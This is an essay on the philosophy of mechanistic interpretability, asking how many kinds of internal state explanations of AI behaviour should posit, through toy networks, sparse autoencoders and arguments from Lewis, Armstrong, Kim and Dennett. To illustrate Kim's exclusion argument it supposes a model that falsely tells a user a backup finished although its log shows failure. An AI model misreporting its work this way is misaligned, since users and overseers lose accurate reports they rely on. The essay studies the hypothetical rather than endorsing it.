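# How many kinds of internal state should explanations of AI behaviour posit?

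## The question and the terms it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how neural networks compute their outputs. Its researchers explain what a model does by pointing to states inside it, such as the activity of a neuron that responds to the word "blue" or a pattern of numbers that goes with refusing a request. Some explanations use looser terms, such as the model's beliefs or anxiety. Each of these is a *kind of internal state*, meaning a type of state that can recur across inputs and that an explanation can cite. Researchers disagree about how many kinds an explanation should include, even for a network small enough to describe in a paragraph.

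### Eggs and cubes

Suppose an image model has learned to sort pictures into blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes. Researchers have examined it on twenty pictures. At one layer (one stage of the computation), the model registers whether the object is red or blue and whether it is an egg or a cube, and the next layer combines the two to produce a word. The model also registers a few other properties, such as a furry or slightly translucent surface, which affect the answer a little. How many features does the first of these layers have?

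The obvious count is two features, colour and shape, and someone who had written the network's weights by hand to work this way would certainly give that answer. But four is also defensible, with one feature for each type of object, and so is twenty, with one for each picture. The twenty-feature list amounts to a lookup table, and a table that gives the right answer for every input anyone cares about correctly describes what the network does on those inputs.

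The twenty pictures cannot settle the matter because feature lists of different lengths can describe the same outputs. If we ignore the lesser properties, we can write the layer's output as *h* = *cu* + *sv*, where *u* and *v* are two fixed lists of numbers, *c* is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and *s* is +1 for an egg and −1 for a cube. A red egg then produces *u* + *v*, a blue egg −*u* + *v*, a red cube *u* − *v* and a blue cube −*u* − *v*. We can also treat each of these four sums as a separate object feature and describe *h* as "one of four object features is on", without changing the numbers. We get the longest list by naming each picture's *h* separately.

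The accounts differ on new pictures, such as a purple egg. On the two-feature account, *c* lands near zero while *s* stays at +1, so the model should split its output between the two egg words and not produce the cube words. The four-feature list doesn't predict this, because four unrelated detectors could respond to a purple egg in any proportion, and the lookup table has no row for it. The accounts also differ on interventions on the model's internal state. On the two-feature account, reversing *c* while the model processes a blue egg should make it answer "red egg", but the four-feature list has no separate colour feature to reverse.

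The two-feature account is better here because the example stipulates how the network works, but it isn't better in every respect. If blue eggs tend to be furry and blue cubes translucent, the four typical activations no longer lie in one plane, and a strictly two-feature account loses information that the four-feature list keeps. The four-feature list also has a practical use. Software testers divide a program's inputs into classes that the program treats alike and then test each class. Someone who had confirmed that this network's internals behave alike within each of the four types could test it the same way. Nobody wrote the weights of a large language model by hand, so there is no stipulated answer to look up for such a model.

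### The parts of a network and the tools for studying them

Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, its *activation*, and passes that list on. A *neuron* is a single unit of a layer and contributes one number to the list. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reserve the word for places where the architecture makes each position in the list special, typically because a nonlinear function acts on every number separately. Elsewhere, one could rotate the whole coordinate system and adjust the weights that follow without changing the model's output.

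A list of a thousand numbers is a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, and *u* and *v* in the egg example are *directions* in such a space. Much work assumes that models represent properties as directions, so that a property is more strongly present the further the activation extends along its direction, and adding the direction to the activation shifts behaviour accordingly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

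Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*. The directions overlap, so one feature's presence looks like the faint presence of its neighbours. This interference stays low if the features rarely occur together.

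Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the trade-off in tiny networks that had to fit five synthetic features into two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because a neuron can come to respond to several features even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

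A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to break activations into parts. It rebuilds each activation *h* as approximately *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are learned directions and the entries of *z* are how strongly each direction is active. Each learned unit is called a *latent* and is a candidate for a feature. There are usually several times as many latents as numbers in *h*. In the standard version, training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activation and the summed size of the entries of *z*. The second penalty leaves only a few latents active on any one input.

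In the egg and cube example, if *u* and *v* are perpendicular and of length one, that penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 for describing a red egg as colour plus shape. It is only √2, about 1.41, for a single latent that points in the "red egg" direction. Training would therefore favour the four-feature list, although the network, by stipulation, uses only two. A much wider autoencoder might give every picture its own latent, an extreme case of feature splitting.

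A sparse autoencoder supplies a set of directions that rebuilds the activations well, but Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that this does not establish that the set is the only one that could. Training an autoencoder may not even be necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a model's MLP blocks, which transform each position of the text separately, are already as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders provide.

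A *circuit* is a set of components or features, and the connections between them, that together produce some behaviour. In a well-known example, two attention heads, which are components that carry information from one position in a text to another, work together to let a model pick up a pattern from its prompt.

Researchers can read a state or interfere with it to find out what it does. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a chosen property from the activations. *Steering* means adding a direction to the activations and watching how behaviour changes. *Ablation* means removing a component, for instance by setting its output to zero, and seeing what the model does differently.

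These methods support conclusions of different strength, which Joshi and colleagues illustrate with refusal. If a probe can predict from one layer whether a model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable at that layer. But earlier layers may encode some other property that causes both the probe's reading and the refusal. If intervening at the probed layer changes how often the model refuses, a state there has *causal efficacy*, meaning that changing it while holding the rest fixed as far as possible changes what the model does. This still doesn't show that the state is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the same intervention would work on untested prompts.

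### What researchers mean by "feature"

In most of the literature, a feature is roughly a property that a model represents, usually as a direction in activation space. The word has at least three uses within this loose definition.

When asked to define features, researchers tend to say that they are the primitives of the algorithm the network implements, like the variables a programmer recovers by decompiling software. This is the most demanding use of the term, and it presupposes that there is one such algorithm to find. The best candidates for genuine primitives come from very small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, and even there they are hard to identify. In one network that had learned modular addition (addition that wraps round, like hours on a clock), researchers first checked every possible input and concluded that one layer multiplied sines and cosines, but they could not explain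 how. A later proposal was that the layer approximated two quadratic functions and took their difference. Further analysis found that it was approximating an integral. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* also points out that a network could run entirely on primitives while many of them matched no concept that a human would recognise.

In practice, people mostly use "feature" more loosely, to mean a noticeable property of the input that the model represents and whose representation they can manipulate to change behaviour in a sensible way. "The text is in French" is a feature in this sense, whether or not it is a primitive. Barez and colleagues use a similar definition, which requires a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. They add that a model may have several such structures for the same concept.

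Theorists often skip the question and stipulate the features. In the pentagon experiment, for example, the experimenters put five features into the input, so they knew from the start how many there were.

An ambiguity affects all of this, and Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace it to the distinction philosophers draw between the vehicle of a representation and its content. "The Golden Gate Bridge feature" can mean a direction inside the model (the vehicle) or the bridge that the direction stands for (the content). Two people can therefore reach different totals without disagreeing if one counts vehicles and the other counts contents, for instance when a model has three separate directions for the same bridge.

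### Sparse and abundant

Philosophers have run into the same counting problem with properties in general. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, David Lewis (1983) used "property" for any class of things, so being golden, being golden or wooden, and belonging to Fred all count as properties. He called such properties *abundant* and contrasted them with D. M. Armstrong's universals, which are *sparse*, meaning there are only as many as it takes to account for the real resemblances between things and for their causal powers. Being golden or wooden is not a universal in this sense, because sharing it does not make a gold ring and a wooden spoon resemble each other, and it gives neither of them any causal powers.

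Lewis complained that abundance makes properties useless for telling things apart, since any two objects share infinitely many. A finite version of the problem arises with the twenty pictures, which can form 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, different groups. Any two pictures appear together in exactly 2¹⁸, or 262,144, of these groups, so two blue eggs share as many groups as a blue egg and a red cube. If groups based on colour or shape counted no more than the rest, the blue eggs would be no more alike than any other pair.

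Elhage and colleagues faced a smaller version of this question when they tried to define "feature". They considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but hesitated because "cat" and "car" seem like features while "cat plus car" seems like a mixture of them. Restricting features to properties people can understand seemed too narrow, since a model might discover something people do not yet understand. They tentatively defined features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that this definition is slightly circular.

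Applied to AI models, Lewis's distinction separates *sparse kinds*, the few kinds of internal state that mark real similarity and carry causal powers, from *abundant descriptions*, one for every way of grouping a model's states, whether or not the grouping plays any causal role. Many descriptions are hard to place in either group. "Anxious", "deceptive" and "believes that the user is a doctor" are *higher-order descriptions*: each picks out a pattern across many low-level states, and those states may differ from one occasion to the next. Lewis gives pain as a similar example. He suggests that all people in pain share the property of being in some state or other that plays the role of pain, presumably not the same state in every case. He thought that no sparse universal would correspond to this property, but that the claim about what people in pain share was true and required an abundant property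 to make sense of it. He therefore kept both sparse universals and abundant properties, and used them for different purposes.

He also allowed that naturalness comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* reconstructs from his remarks an account on which a property is more natural the more simply it can be defined in terms of the perfectly natural ones. By this measure, cats and pencils are fairly natural groupings and random assortments are very unnatural ones. The entry calls it an open question whether the account succeeds. If something like it does, a word such as "anxious" could name a fairly natural kind of state in a language model without naming a basic one.

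The "sparse" in "sparse autoencoder" is an engineering term for *sparse activity*, which means that only a few units of a large set are active on any one input. It does not mean that the list of kinds is short. An autoencoder with a million latents, of which a few dozen are active at a time, has very sparse activity but an enormous list of candidate kinds. In the egg example, the two-feature account has the shortest list but uses both features on every picture, while the twenty-feature table has the longest list but uses only one entry at a time.

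### Types, instances and commitment

The dispute is about how many types of state a model has, but arguments about "how many states" often confuse types with instances. Over twenty pictures, the two-feature account has two types and forty instances, because each picture gets one reading for colour and one for shape. The four-feature list has four types and twenty active instances, and the lookup table has twenty types and twenty active instances. The account with the most types therefore has half as many instances as the account with the fewest. Similarly, a language model reading a long document may pass through the same type of state thousands of times, at different words and perhaps in different layers, and it still counts as one type.

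Someone can use a description without settling whether what it names is real. An engineer may call a model anxious because the word helps to predict the next reply, and have no opinion on whether anything in the network corresponds to anxiety. Lewis similarly suspended judgement about whether universals exist and insisted only that something had to fill their role. Joshi and colleagues make the related point that evidence that fixes a quantity uniquely shows what can be recovered from the model, which is different from showing what entities exist. Some philosophers also doubt that some properties are objectively more natural than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, they regard talk of "more natural" properties as a projection of human concerns. Someone who agrees with them can still want a short list of kinds of state, for convenience.

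### The two positions

One view, which may be called the *sparse-kinds view*, is that an explanation of a model's behaviour should cite only kinds of state that play a causal role in the network. The *abundant-descriptions view* also allows any higher-order description that helps to predict behaviour, whether or not it has passed a causal test.

Some of the field's working vocabulary tends to favour explanations with few kinds of internal state. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from many institutions, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) ask how best to carve a neural network "at its joints". They also note that models may rely on cues quite different from ours, which is a reason not to take the list of kinds from ordinary human vocabulary. Image models tend to recognise elephants more by the texture of the hide than by the shape, and some have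 identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. An explanation of the fish models that cited "fish shape" would fit most of the photographs but misdescribe what the network detects.

But the same review treats concept-based work as an approach of equal standing. In this work, researchers start from a concept they already have and look for the part of the network that corresponds to it. Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without supposing that only one of these levels is real, and Williams and colleagues would likewise judge a decomposition of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. This position is more permissive than the sparse-kinds view, but it is still far from admitting everything.

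Most researchers hold some version of this middle position, often without saying so. They will use a four-feature list when it helps with testing and a two-feature list when they want to know what happens to a purple egg, but they don't find "picture 7 or picture 12" useful.

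## Arguments for admitting only kinds that do causal work

"Picture 7 or picture 12" is a well-defined kind of state. A probe could learn to detect it, and it could appear in a true explanation. Anyone who wants to leave it off the list needs a reason, and metaphysicians have argued for several decades about what such a reason could be.

### Laws and causes in Lewis

Lewis argued that abundant properties cannot capture similarity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics* also lists other purposes for which he thought them inadequate, including accounts of laws of nature, causation and the content of thoughts.

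Lewis held that a law of nature is a regularity that belongs to the system of truths that best balances simplicity and information. But a system's simplicity depends on its vocabulary. For any system S, however complicated, we can introduce a predicate F that applies to all and only the things in worlds where S holds. S then follows from one short axiom, "everything is F". If that counts as simple, the best system may as well include every truth, and every accidental regularity becomes a law. Lewis therefore allowed the axioms to use only words for perfectly natural properties.

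The same trick works on a language model. Let G be the property an activation has when it occurs in a model with exactly the same weights as this one. The claim "All of this model's activations are G" then entails what the model would output for any input, and it posits only one kind of state, but it doesn't help anyone predict anything. So a short list of kinds counts in an explanation's favour only if there are restrictions on which kinds the list may include.

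Lewis thought that physicists discover natural properties and laws together. They posited the quark colours, for instance, because they could not find satisfactory laws without them. Anyone could have known in advance that different neutrinos belong to different classes, so this was not what physicists discovered when they found that neutrinos are not all alike. Elanor Taylor's *Naturalness* gives examples of classes that a neutrino belongs to anyway, such as the set of neutrinos and tigers, and the set of things with a name coined in 1933. Two activations likewise differ in any number of ways, and it takes an experiment to show that one of these differences determines whether a model refuses a request.

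Lewis's example about causes bears directly on words like "anxious". Someone puts butter in a hot skillet, and the skillet's rapidly moving molecules melt it. Heat is whatever plays a certain familiar role, and in our world molecular motion plays it, though a fluid might have done so instead. The skillet's containing *whatever plays the heat role* is supposedly a second event, at the same time and place as the molecular motion. Lewis denied that it was a genuine event, because counting it as another cause of the melting would multiply causes by a verbal trick. The property behind it is highly disjunctive, since all sorts of things could play the role, and extrinsic, since what plays the role depends on what goes on elsewhere. Similarly, if forced to choose, he would say that the stresses frozen into a glass made it break, not its fragility.

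By this reasoning, a particular pattern of activations may well have caused a model to apologise, and a researcher can call that pattern anxiety if it plays the anxiety role in this model. But being in some state or other that plays the anxiety role isn't a further cause of the apology.

Attributions of belief need a restriction too. Lewis imagined interpreting a subject by assigning a probability and a desirability to every possible world, requiring only that the assignment make sense of the subject's behaviour. If two worlds agree on all the subject's evidence and behaviour, swapping their probabilities and desirabilities gives an assignment that makes equally good sense of the behaviour. One could therefore interpret a model that always answers "Paris" as believing that the capital of France is Paris whenever anyone asks and Lyon whenever nobody does. Lewis again proposed favouring contents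 that involve fairly natural properties.

### Armstrong's test

Armstrong (1989), in *Universals*, ties sparse properties more closely to causes. On his view, a genuine universal gives anything that has it the power to act in some way. A thing with a certain mass, for example, can push down a scale pan. He therefore rejects disjunctive universals such as "golden or wooden". An object with electric charge C can already repel things with like charge, and satisfying "has charge C or has mass M" adds nothing to that power.

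Negative properties fail the causal test for similar reasons. Armstrong thinks that positive factors do the causing both when someone dies for lack of water and when the rest of us stay alive for lack of poison. People say that lack of water caused the death, but they are reluctant to say that lack of poison keeps us alive. Conjunctive properties pass the test, because a thing with both C and M has powers that it would not have with only one of them. The two together may even do more than the sum of what each would do alone.

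In the egg and cube network, then, "red or egg" fails the test and "red and egg" passes. This is a small problem for anyone who hoped the test would select the two-feature account, because "red and egg" is on the four-feature list. Armstrong did tolerate some redundancy. According to Lewis, he did so because the world might be infinitely complex, in which case no minimal list would exist. That reason does not apply to a neural network, which has finitely many parts.

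Absences are also hard to dismiss in a neural network, where a later layer can respond to a zero as it can to any other number. Researchers may reasonably want to say that a model complied because its refusal direction was inactive. Jonathan Schaffer, a metaphysician at Rutgers University, has defended the view that absences can be causes, so one can require kinds to do causal work without accepting Armstrong's ban on absences.

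Armstrong also warned against inferring kinds from vocabulary. He took up Wittgenstein's remark that nothing is common to all games and gave a simplified example of how this could be true. Five games might have the properties FGHJ, GHJK, HJKL, JKLM and KLMN. Each game shares three properties with the next, but the first and last share none. The word "game" applies to them because of genuine properties they have, even though there is no property of gamehood. The word "anxious" could apply to a language model in the same way. Armstrong thought that only science can tell us which universals there are, and that physics has a special position among the sciences.

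The Eleatic principle is the rule that we should count only things with causal powers as existing. Colyvan (1998), in *Can the Eleatic Principle be Justified?*, lists Armstrong among its supporters and finds problems with each of the arguments for it. A researcher explaining a model's behaviour needs only a weaker principle, that an explanation of why the model did something should cite what made it do so. This leaves open whether anything else exists.

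### Fundamental kinds or scientific kinds

A causal test could still give very different lists of kinds depending on the level at which researchers apply it. In *Two Conceptions of Sparse Properties* (2004), Schaffer asks whether the sparse properties are only the fundamental ones or all those that figure in the sciences, including higher-level ones. Lewis and Armstrong had wanted sparse properties to account for similarity and causal powers and also to form a minimal basis for describing the world. These demands conflict because only the fundamental properties are minimal, but things also resemble and affect each other in chemical and biological ways. Schaffer concludes that sparse properties should come from all levels.

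For a neural network, the list of fundamental items would be very short: weights, activations and a few operations such as multiplication and addition. Everything else follows from these. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes the resulting kind of explanation, a trace of the network's entire computation on a given input, which formally proves that the network produces its output. Such a trace exists for every network and input, but it is neither concise nor illuminating. It also gives no reason to group one refusal with another, because the traces of two refusals may have hardly any numbers in common.

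If sparse kinds can be scientific kinds, features and circuits may qualify the way enzymes and cells do. But then someone has to decide which higher-level properties are scientific. Biologists can point to the properties their successful theories use, while interpretability researchers still disagree about what a feature is.

Schaffer also argues, in *What Not to Multiply without Necessity* (2015), that the ban on multiplying entities applies only to fundamental ones, which weakens one common motive for short lists. If he is right, a researcher can list a million features without breaking the ban, provided that the weights and activations determine all of them. Anyone who objects to the list would have to argue that most of its entries explain nothing.

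### Kim's exclusion argument

An argument by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim could rule out higher-level kinds altogether. Kim asked how an event that already has a physical cause could also have a mental one. The argument applies to networks with little change. Suppose a model tells a user that a backup has finished, although the log in its context shows that it failed. Suppose also that researchers have found a "deception" state, D, and that on this occasion a particular set of activations, A, realises it. The premises are as follows.

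1. D causes the lie.
2. D is not identical to A, since different activations could realise the same state on another occasion.
3. D depends on the activations, so that anything that fixes A also fixes D.
4. A is sufficient for the lie. Given A, the weights and the arithmetic determine the output, if we hold constant the random draw that picks each word.
5. If an event has a sufficient cause, then nothing else causes it at the same time, except in cases of overdetermination, as when two bullets arrive together and either would have killed.
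6. The lie is not a case of overdetermination.

These claims cannot all be true. Given premise 4, there is a sufficient cause, and premises 5 and 6 rule out any other, so D either has no effect or is the same thing as A. Premise 4 is an empirical hypothesis about brains, but it is almost true by definition for a neural network.

Premises 5 and 6 are more open to doubt. The commentary *Kim on Causal Exclusion* quotes Kim as saying that two independent sufficient causes would overdetermine the effect, which "seems absurd". But by premise 3, D and A are not independent in the way two bullets are. Kim stated his principle in terms of "complete" and "independent" explanations, and the commentary notes that he declined to define either word and relied on examples to clarify them. Schaffer argues in *Overdetermining Causes* (2003) that even in true cases of overdetermination, each factor is a cause.

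The argument may also rule out too much. The voltages in a processor are sufficient for whatever the processor does, and the same model can run on different chips. So we can substitute voltages for A and activations for D, and conclude that activations never cause anything. Repeating the step rules out causes in chemistry, biology and everything else above fundamental physics. Anyone who uses the argument to strike "deceptive" off the list must therefore also strike "neuron 55 is active".

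Kim answered that some large-scale properties escape the argument. A table with a mass of ten kilograms has powers that none of its particles has, because the mass belongs to the whole table. On his account, the argument threatens properties defined by a causal role, because the state that fills the role already causes the effects. If this distinction holds up, the argument does not rule out directions in activation space, since a weighted combination of a thousand neurons can have effects that no single neuron has. It still threatens the property of being in "some state or other that plays the deception role", which is roughly the conclusion that Lewis's butter example supported.

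### The pigeon and the right amount of detail

Stephen Yablo replied to Kim that causes described in more and less detail need not compete. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) sets out his example, in which a trainer has taught a pigeon, Sophie, to peck only at red targets. Sophie pecks at a scarlet target. It is better to say that the target's being red caused the peck than that its being scarlet did, because "scarlet" is too specific and other shades of red would have worked as well. Yablo calls the better cause more *proportional* to the effect. He also makes the stronger claim that the statement about red is true here and the one about scarlet is false.

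The exact activations behind the lie about the backup are like scarlet, in that they are more specific than the effect requires. The model would presumably still have lied if one of their thousands of numbers had differed in the fifth decimal place. The deception state is more like red, so proportionality favours the higher-level cause, contrary to Kim's conclusion.

*Crimson brain, red mind* argues that mental states are not related to physical states as red is to scarlet. One of its arguments is that a specific property cannot be a version of more than one general property in the relevant sense. But one set of activations can realise "deceptive", "writing in French" and "discussing backups" at once. This objection seems right, but it undermines only the analogy with colour. We can still ask whether the lie would have occurred if the details of the activations had been different, whatever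 we call the relation between those details and the state.

Using proportionality to get a short list raises a more serious difficulty. Suppose the model also lies whenever its developer instructs it to, without entering D. Then "D or instructed to lie" matches the lying better than D does, so it is the more proportional cause. This disjunction fails Armstrong's test. Researchers can use proportionality to decide how much detail to include, but they need some other ground for rejecting gerrymandered causes.

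The philosopher of science James Woodward holds that X causes Y if some intervention that changes X, with other causes held fixed, would change Y. Premise 3 of Kim's argument makes it impossible by definition to change D while holding A fixed. Woodward concludes that requiring such a change was never appropriate for variables related in this way, so D's failure to meet the requirement is no evidence that D does no causal work.

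He adds the notion of *conditional irrelevance*. Low-level details are conditionally irrelevant to an effect if changing them makes no difference to the effect as long as the higher-level variable keeps the same value. Suppose a model lies whenever the activities of two neurons add up to more than 1. Activities of 0.9 and 0.4 produce a lie, and so do 0.3 and 1.0, since both pairs add up to 1.3. Activities of 0.3 and 0.4 don't, since they add up to only 0.7. Once we know the sum, knowing the separate values doesn't help us predict whether the model will lie.

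The details may still show which lie the model will tell, because they are irrelevant only relative to a chosen effect. D could explain why the model lied about the backup without explaining why it said that the backup had finished at noon. In a large network, irrelevance will also usually hold only approximately. Theorists of causal abstraction have since built formal tests around a related requirement. In his later work, Woodward concludes only that proportionality permits coarse-grained causes, not that it requires them. D and A can then both stay on the list, and which one to cite depends on the effect being explained.

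### Hoel's four states

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has defended a bolder claim, that a coarse description can contain *more* causal information than the fine-grained description beneath it. He measures causal information with a quantity called *effective information*. An experimenter puts a system into each of its possible states equally often and records the state that follows. Effective information is the average number of bits of information that the later state provides about the starting state. It equals the uncertainty (entropy) of the later state over the whole experiment minus the average uncertainty that remains when the starting state is known.

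Consider a system with four states. From states 1, 2 and 3 it moves at random to any one of those three, each with probability 1/3. From state 4 it always returns to state 4. If the experimenter chooses each state a quarter of the time, each state also comes up next a quarter of the time, which gives an entropy of 2 bits. The uncertainty that remains is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, after states 1 to 3, and zero after state 4. The calculation is:

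- Average remaining uncertainty: ¾ × 1.585 + ¼ × 0 = 1.19 bits
- Effective information of the four-state description: 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits

Merging states 1 to 3 into a single state leaves a system with two states, each always followed by itself. If each is chosen half the time, the next state has an entropy of 1 bit and is fully determined by the current state. Effective information is therefore 1 bit, which is higher than for the description with more kinds.

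One objection is that the two scores come from different experiments. Choosing states "equally often" means choosing state 4 a quarter of the time under the fine description but half the time under the coarse one. If the experimenter instead chooses state 4 half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time under the fine description, the entropy of the next state is 1.79 bits, the average remaining uncertainty is 0.79 bits, and the score is exactly 1 bit. Conversely, choosing the merged state three quarters of the time lowers the coarse description's score to 0.81 bits. When the interventions match, the two descriptions always tie in this example, and merging states can never increase the information in any system.

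Hoel replies that one bit is the most anyone could transmit through this system by choosing its starting state, and that an even spread of interventions reaches this maximum under the coarse description but not under the fine one. This is true, but it concerns the best way to run experiments and does not give the merged state extra causal power. The example does show that merging states 1 to 3 loses nothing, because which of them the system is in makes no difference to what happens next. The distinction between them is therefore conditionally irrelevant in Woodward's sense, which is already a good reason to cite two kinds of state rather than four.

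### Causes in the definition of the field

Ayonrinde and Jaburi include a causal requirement in their definition of mechanistic interpretability, which they define as the study of explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A *model-level* explanation covers only the neural network, not the surrounding software that samples words or calls tools. An *ontic* explanation cites only real entities, and a *causal-mechanistic* one gives a step-by-step account without gaps. "The aether pushed a bottle, and the bottle pushed a pen off the desk" gives steps but isn't ontic, because the aether doesn't exist. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" cites real entities but gives no steps.

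This definition excludes concept-based interpretability, which Sharkey and colleagues treat as an approach of equal standing, and work that explains a model through its attitudes to propositions, such as beliefs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that they intend no criticism and that such work may well be useful. The definition affects only what explanations in terms of beliefs are called, so anyone who doubts their value needs a separate argument.

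Their standard for success is stricter than correct output. An explanation is *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. The lookup table for the twenty pictures gets every answer right, but it has no intermediate steps to compare. They also adopt three conditions, from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, that activations must meet to represent a property. For activations to represent that the user is a doctor, a probe must be able to read this information from them, removing it must make the model worse at its task, and inserting it from another conversation must make the model more likely to mistake, say, a plumber for a doctor.

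These conditions do not by themselves establish that features are real, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi also adapt Hilary Putnam's no-miracles argument for scientific realism. According to this argument, scientific theories make accurate new predictions, which would be miraculous if the theories were far from the truth. The theories are therefore probably close to the truth, and the entities they posit probably exist.

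Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the argument twice. First, a neural network also makes accurate predictions about new data, so its internal representations probably correspond to real structure in the world. Second, if a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at each layer, and the representations it cites pass the causal tests, the explanation probably describes roughly what the network is doing. They conclude that we should be realists about features, understood as the variables of the network's computation, and that each network has a unique ideal explanation in terms of its learned structures.

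The argument gives decent support for the claim that networks contain some real structure worth finding, but much less for the claim that only one account of that structure is correct. As with the eggs and cubes, feature lists of different lengths can make the same predictions on familiar inputs, so accurate predictions on those inputs need not favour one list over another. The argument's own example of a faithful explanation is an account of modular arithmetic, the kind of task on which researchers twice had to re-examine how a single layer worked. Accurate predictions have also come from theories whose central entity did not exist. Augustin Fresnel's theory of light as waves in an aether correctly implied that a bright spot should appear in the middle of a disc's shadow.

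Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves make concessions that are hard to reconcile with a unique list. They accept that the best explanation depends on the concepts and purposes of the person who wants it, and they endorse Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. The egg and cube network has two features at low precision, but furriness and translucency begin to matter at higher precision. Even a realist about all four features can't say how many there are until someone specifies how much error to tolerate. In a companion paper on explanatory virtues, Ayonrinde and Jaburi address the separate question of what makes one valid explanation better than another.

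### What passes the test

A causal test removes many kinds from the abundant list. It excludes properties that a probe can decode but the model never uses, because they don't help explain what the model does. These might include whether the author of a text was left-handed. The test also excludes groupings that depend on outside circumstances, such as "a state of a model released in June", and disjunctions such as "picture 7 or picture 12".

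Neurons, directions and circuits qualify if changing them changes behaviour. A higher-order state such as "deceptive" can also qualify, if researchers can intervene on it and the details of how the activations realise it make little difference to the effect. If "anxious" turns out to be a family like Armstrong's games, each member of the family can count as a separate kind. The state can also lie outside the network. An AI agent may keep a plan in a notes file and act on it over many separate runs of the model, and editing the file would change what the agent does. The test therefore admits the plan, but the model-level clause in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition excludes it.

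Requiring kinds to do causal work doesn't narrow them down enough, because infinitely many directions pass the test. In the egg and cube network, adding enough of *u* to the activation turns a blue egg into a red one. Adding enough of *u* + *v* turns a blue cube into a red egg, and a direction tilted a few degrees away from *u* will still change blue to red. To prefer *u*, we have to bring back Lewis's other requirement, that a sparse kind should mark a real similarity. A red egg differs from a blue egg by 2*u*, and a red cube differs from a blue cube by 2*u* too. Only one pair of objects differs by a multiple of *u* + *v*, and no pair differs by a multiple of the tilted direction.

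## Arguments for admitting any description that predicts

A researcher can check whether the way a network represents red eggs and blue eggs differs by 2*u*, but nobody runs a comparable check before saying that a colleague wants a promotion. People routinely predict each other's behaviour with words like "wants" and "believes", and they did so for thousands of years without looking inside anyone's head. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought this predictive success was reason enough to accept what the words describe.

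Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point, not a physical part of the object. The centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks Dennett ever lost is just as precisely defined and has the same metaphysical status. But physicists can use a centre of gravity to work out when an object will tip over, while the sock point is useless. Dennett suggests that scientists care about this usefulness when they call such a thing real.

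### Bars and gliders

Dennett makes the idea more exact with a picture of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, so the picture shows five black bars. Sending it dot by dot (the "bit map") takes 900 bits, but a short rule can describe the same picture. If a few dots are wrong, the sender can add a list of exceptions, at about ten bits each, and still use far fewer than 900 bits. With enough wrong dots, the list cancels the saving. By Dennett's test, a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

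Giving each picture a name and sending only the name does not shorten the message, because a general system needs a different name for each of the 2⁹⁰⁰ possible pictures, and those names would have to be 900 bits long. The lookup table for the eggs and cubes has the same problem.

Dennett's main example is John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, if exactly two of a cell's eight neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it will be on at the next tick, and otherwise it will be off. These rules determine everything that happens.

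A *glider* is a pattern of five "on" cells that reappears every four ticks, one cell further down and one cell further to the right. To find where a lone glider will be after 400 ticks, we could apply the rules to the whole grid, which takes 400 million updates on a grid of a thousand by a thousand. Or we could divide 400 by four and move the glider 100 cells down and 100 to the right. No cell has moved, and after eight ticks the glider shares no cell with the original, but predicting its position without referring to gliders takes far more work. The shortcut can fail if stray cells collide with the glider and destroy it.

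In principle, gliders and similar patterns can form a general-purpose computer on a grid of about 10¹³ cells. Dennett imagines one that plays chess against itself. An observer could predict its behaviour cell by cell (the *physical stance*) or by treating it as a machine that follows a program (the *design stance*). It takes far less work to treat it as a player that knows the position and wants to win, and to work out the best move. Dennett calls this the *intentional stance*. Its predictions fail whenever the program plays badly, but it replaces trillions of cell updates with a chess problem that a person can solve in their head.

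Dennett held that beliefs have causal powers, though some readers took him to mean the opposite. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what the sign means to passers-by affects the crowd more than changing its colour. These ordinary experiments show that the belief the sign produces makes a difference. So Dennett also accepts a kind of causal test, but he doesn't require a separate state in the head for each belief, as the sparse-kinds view does.

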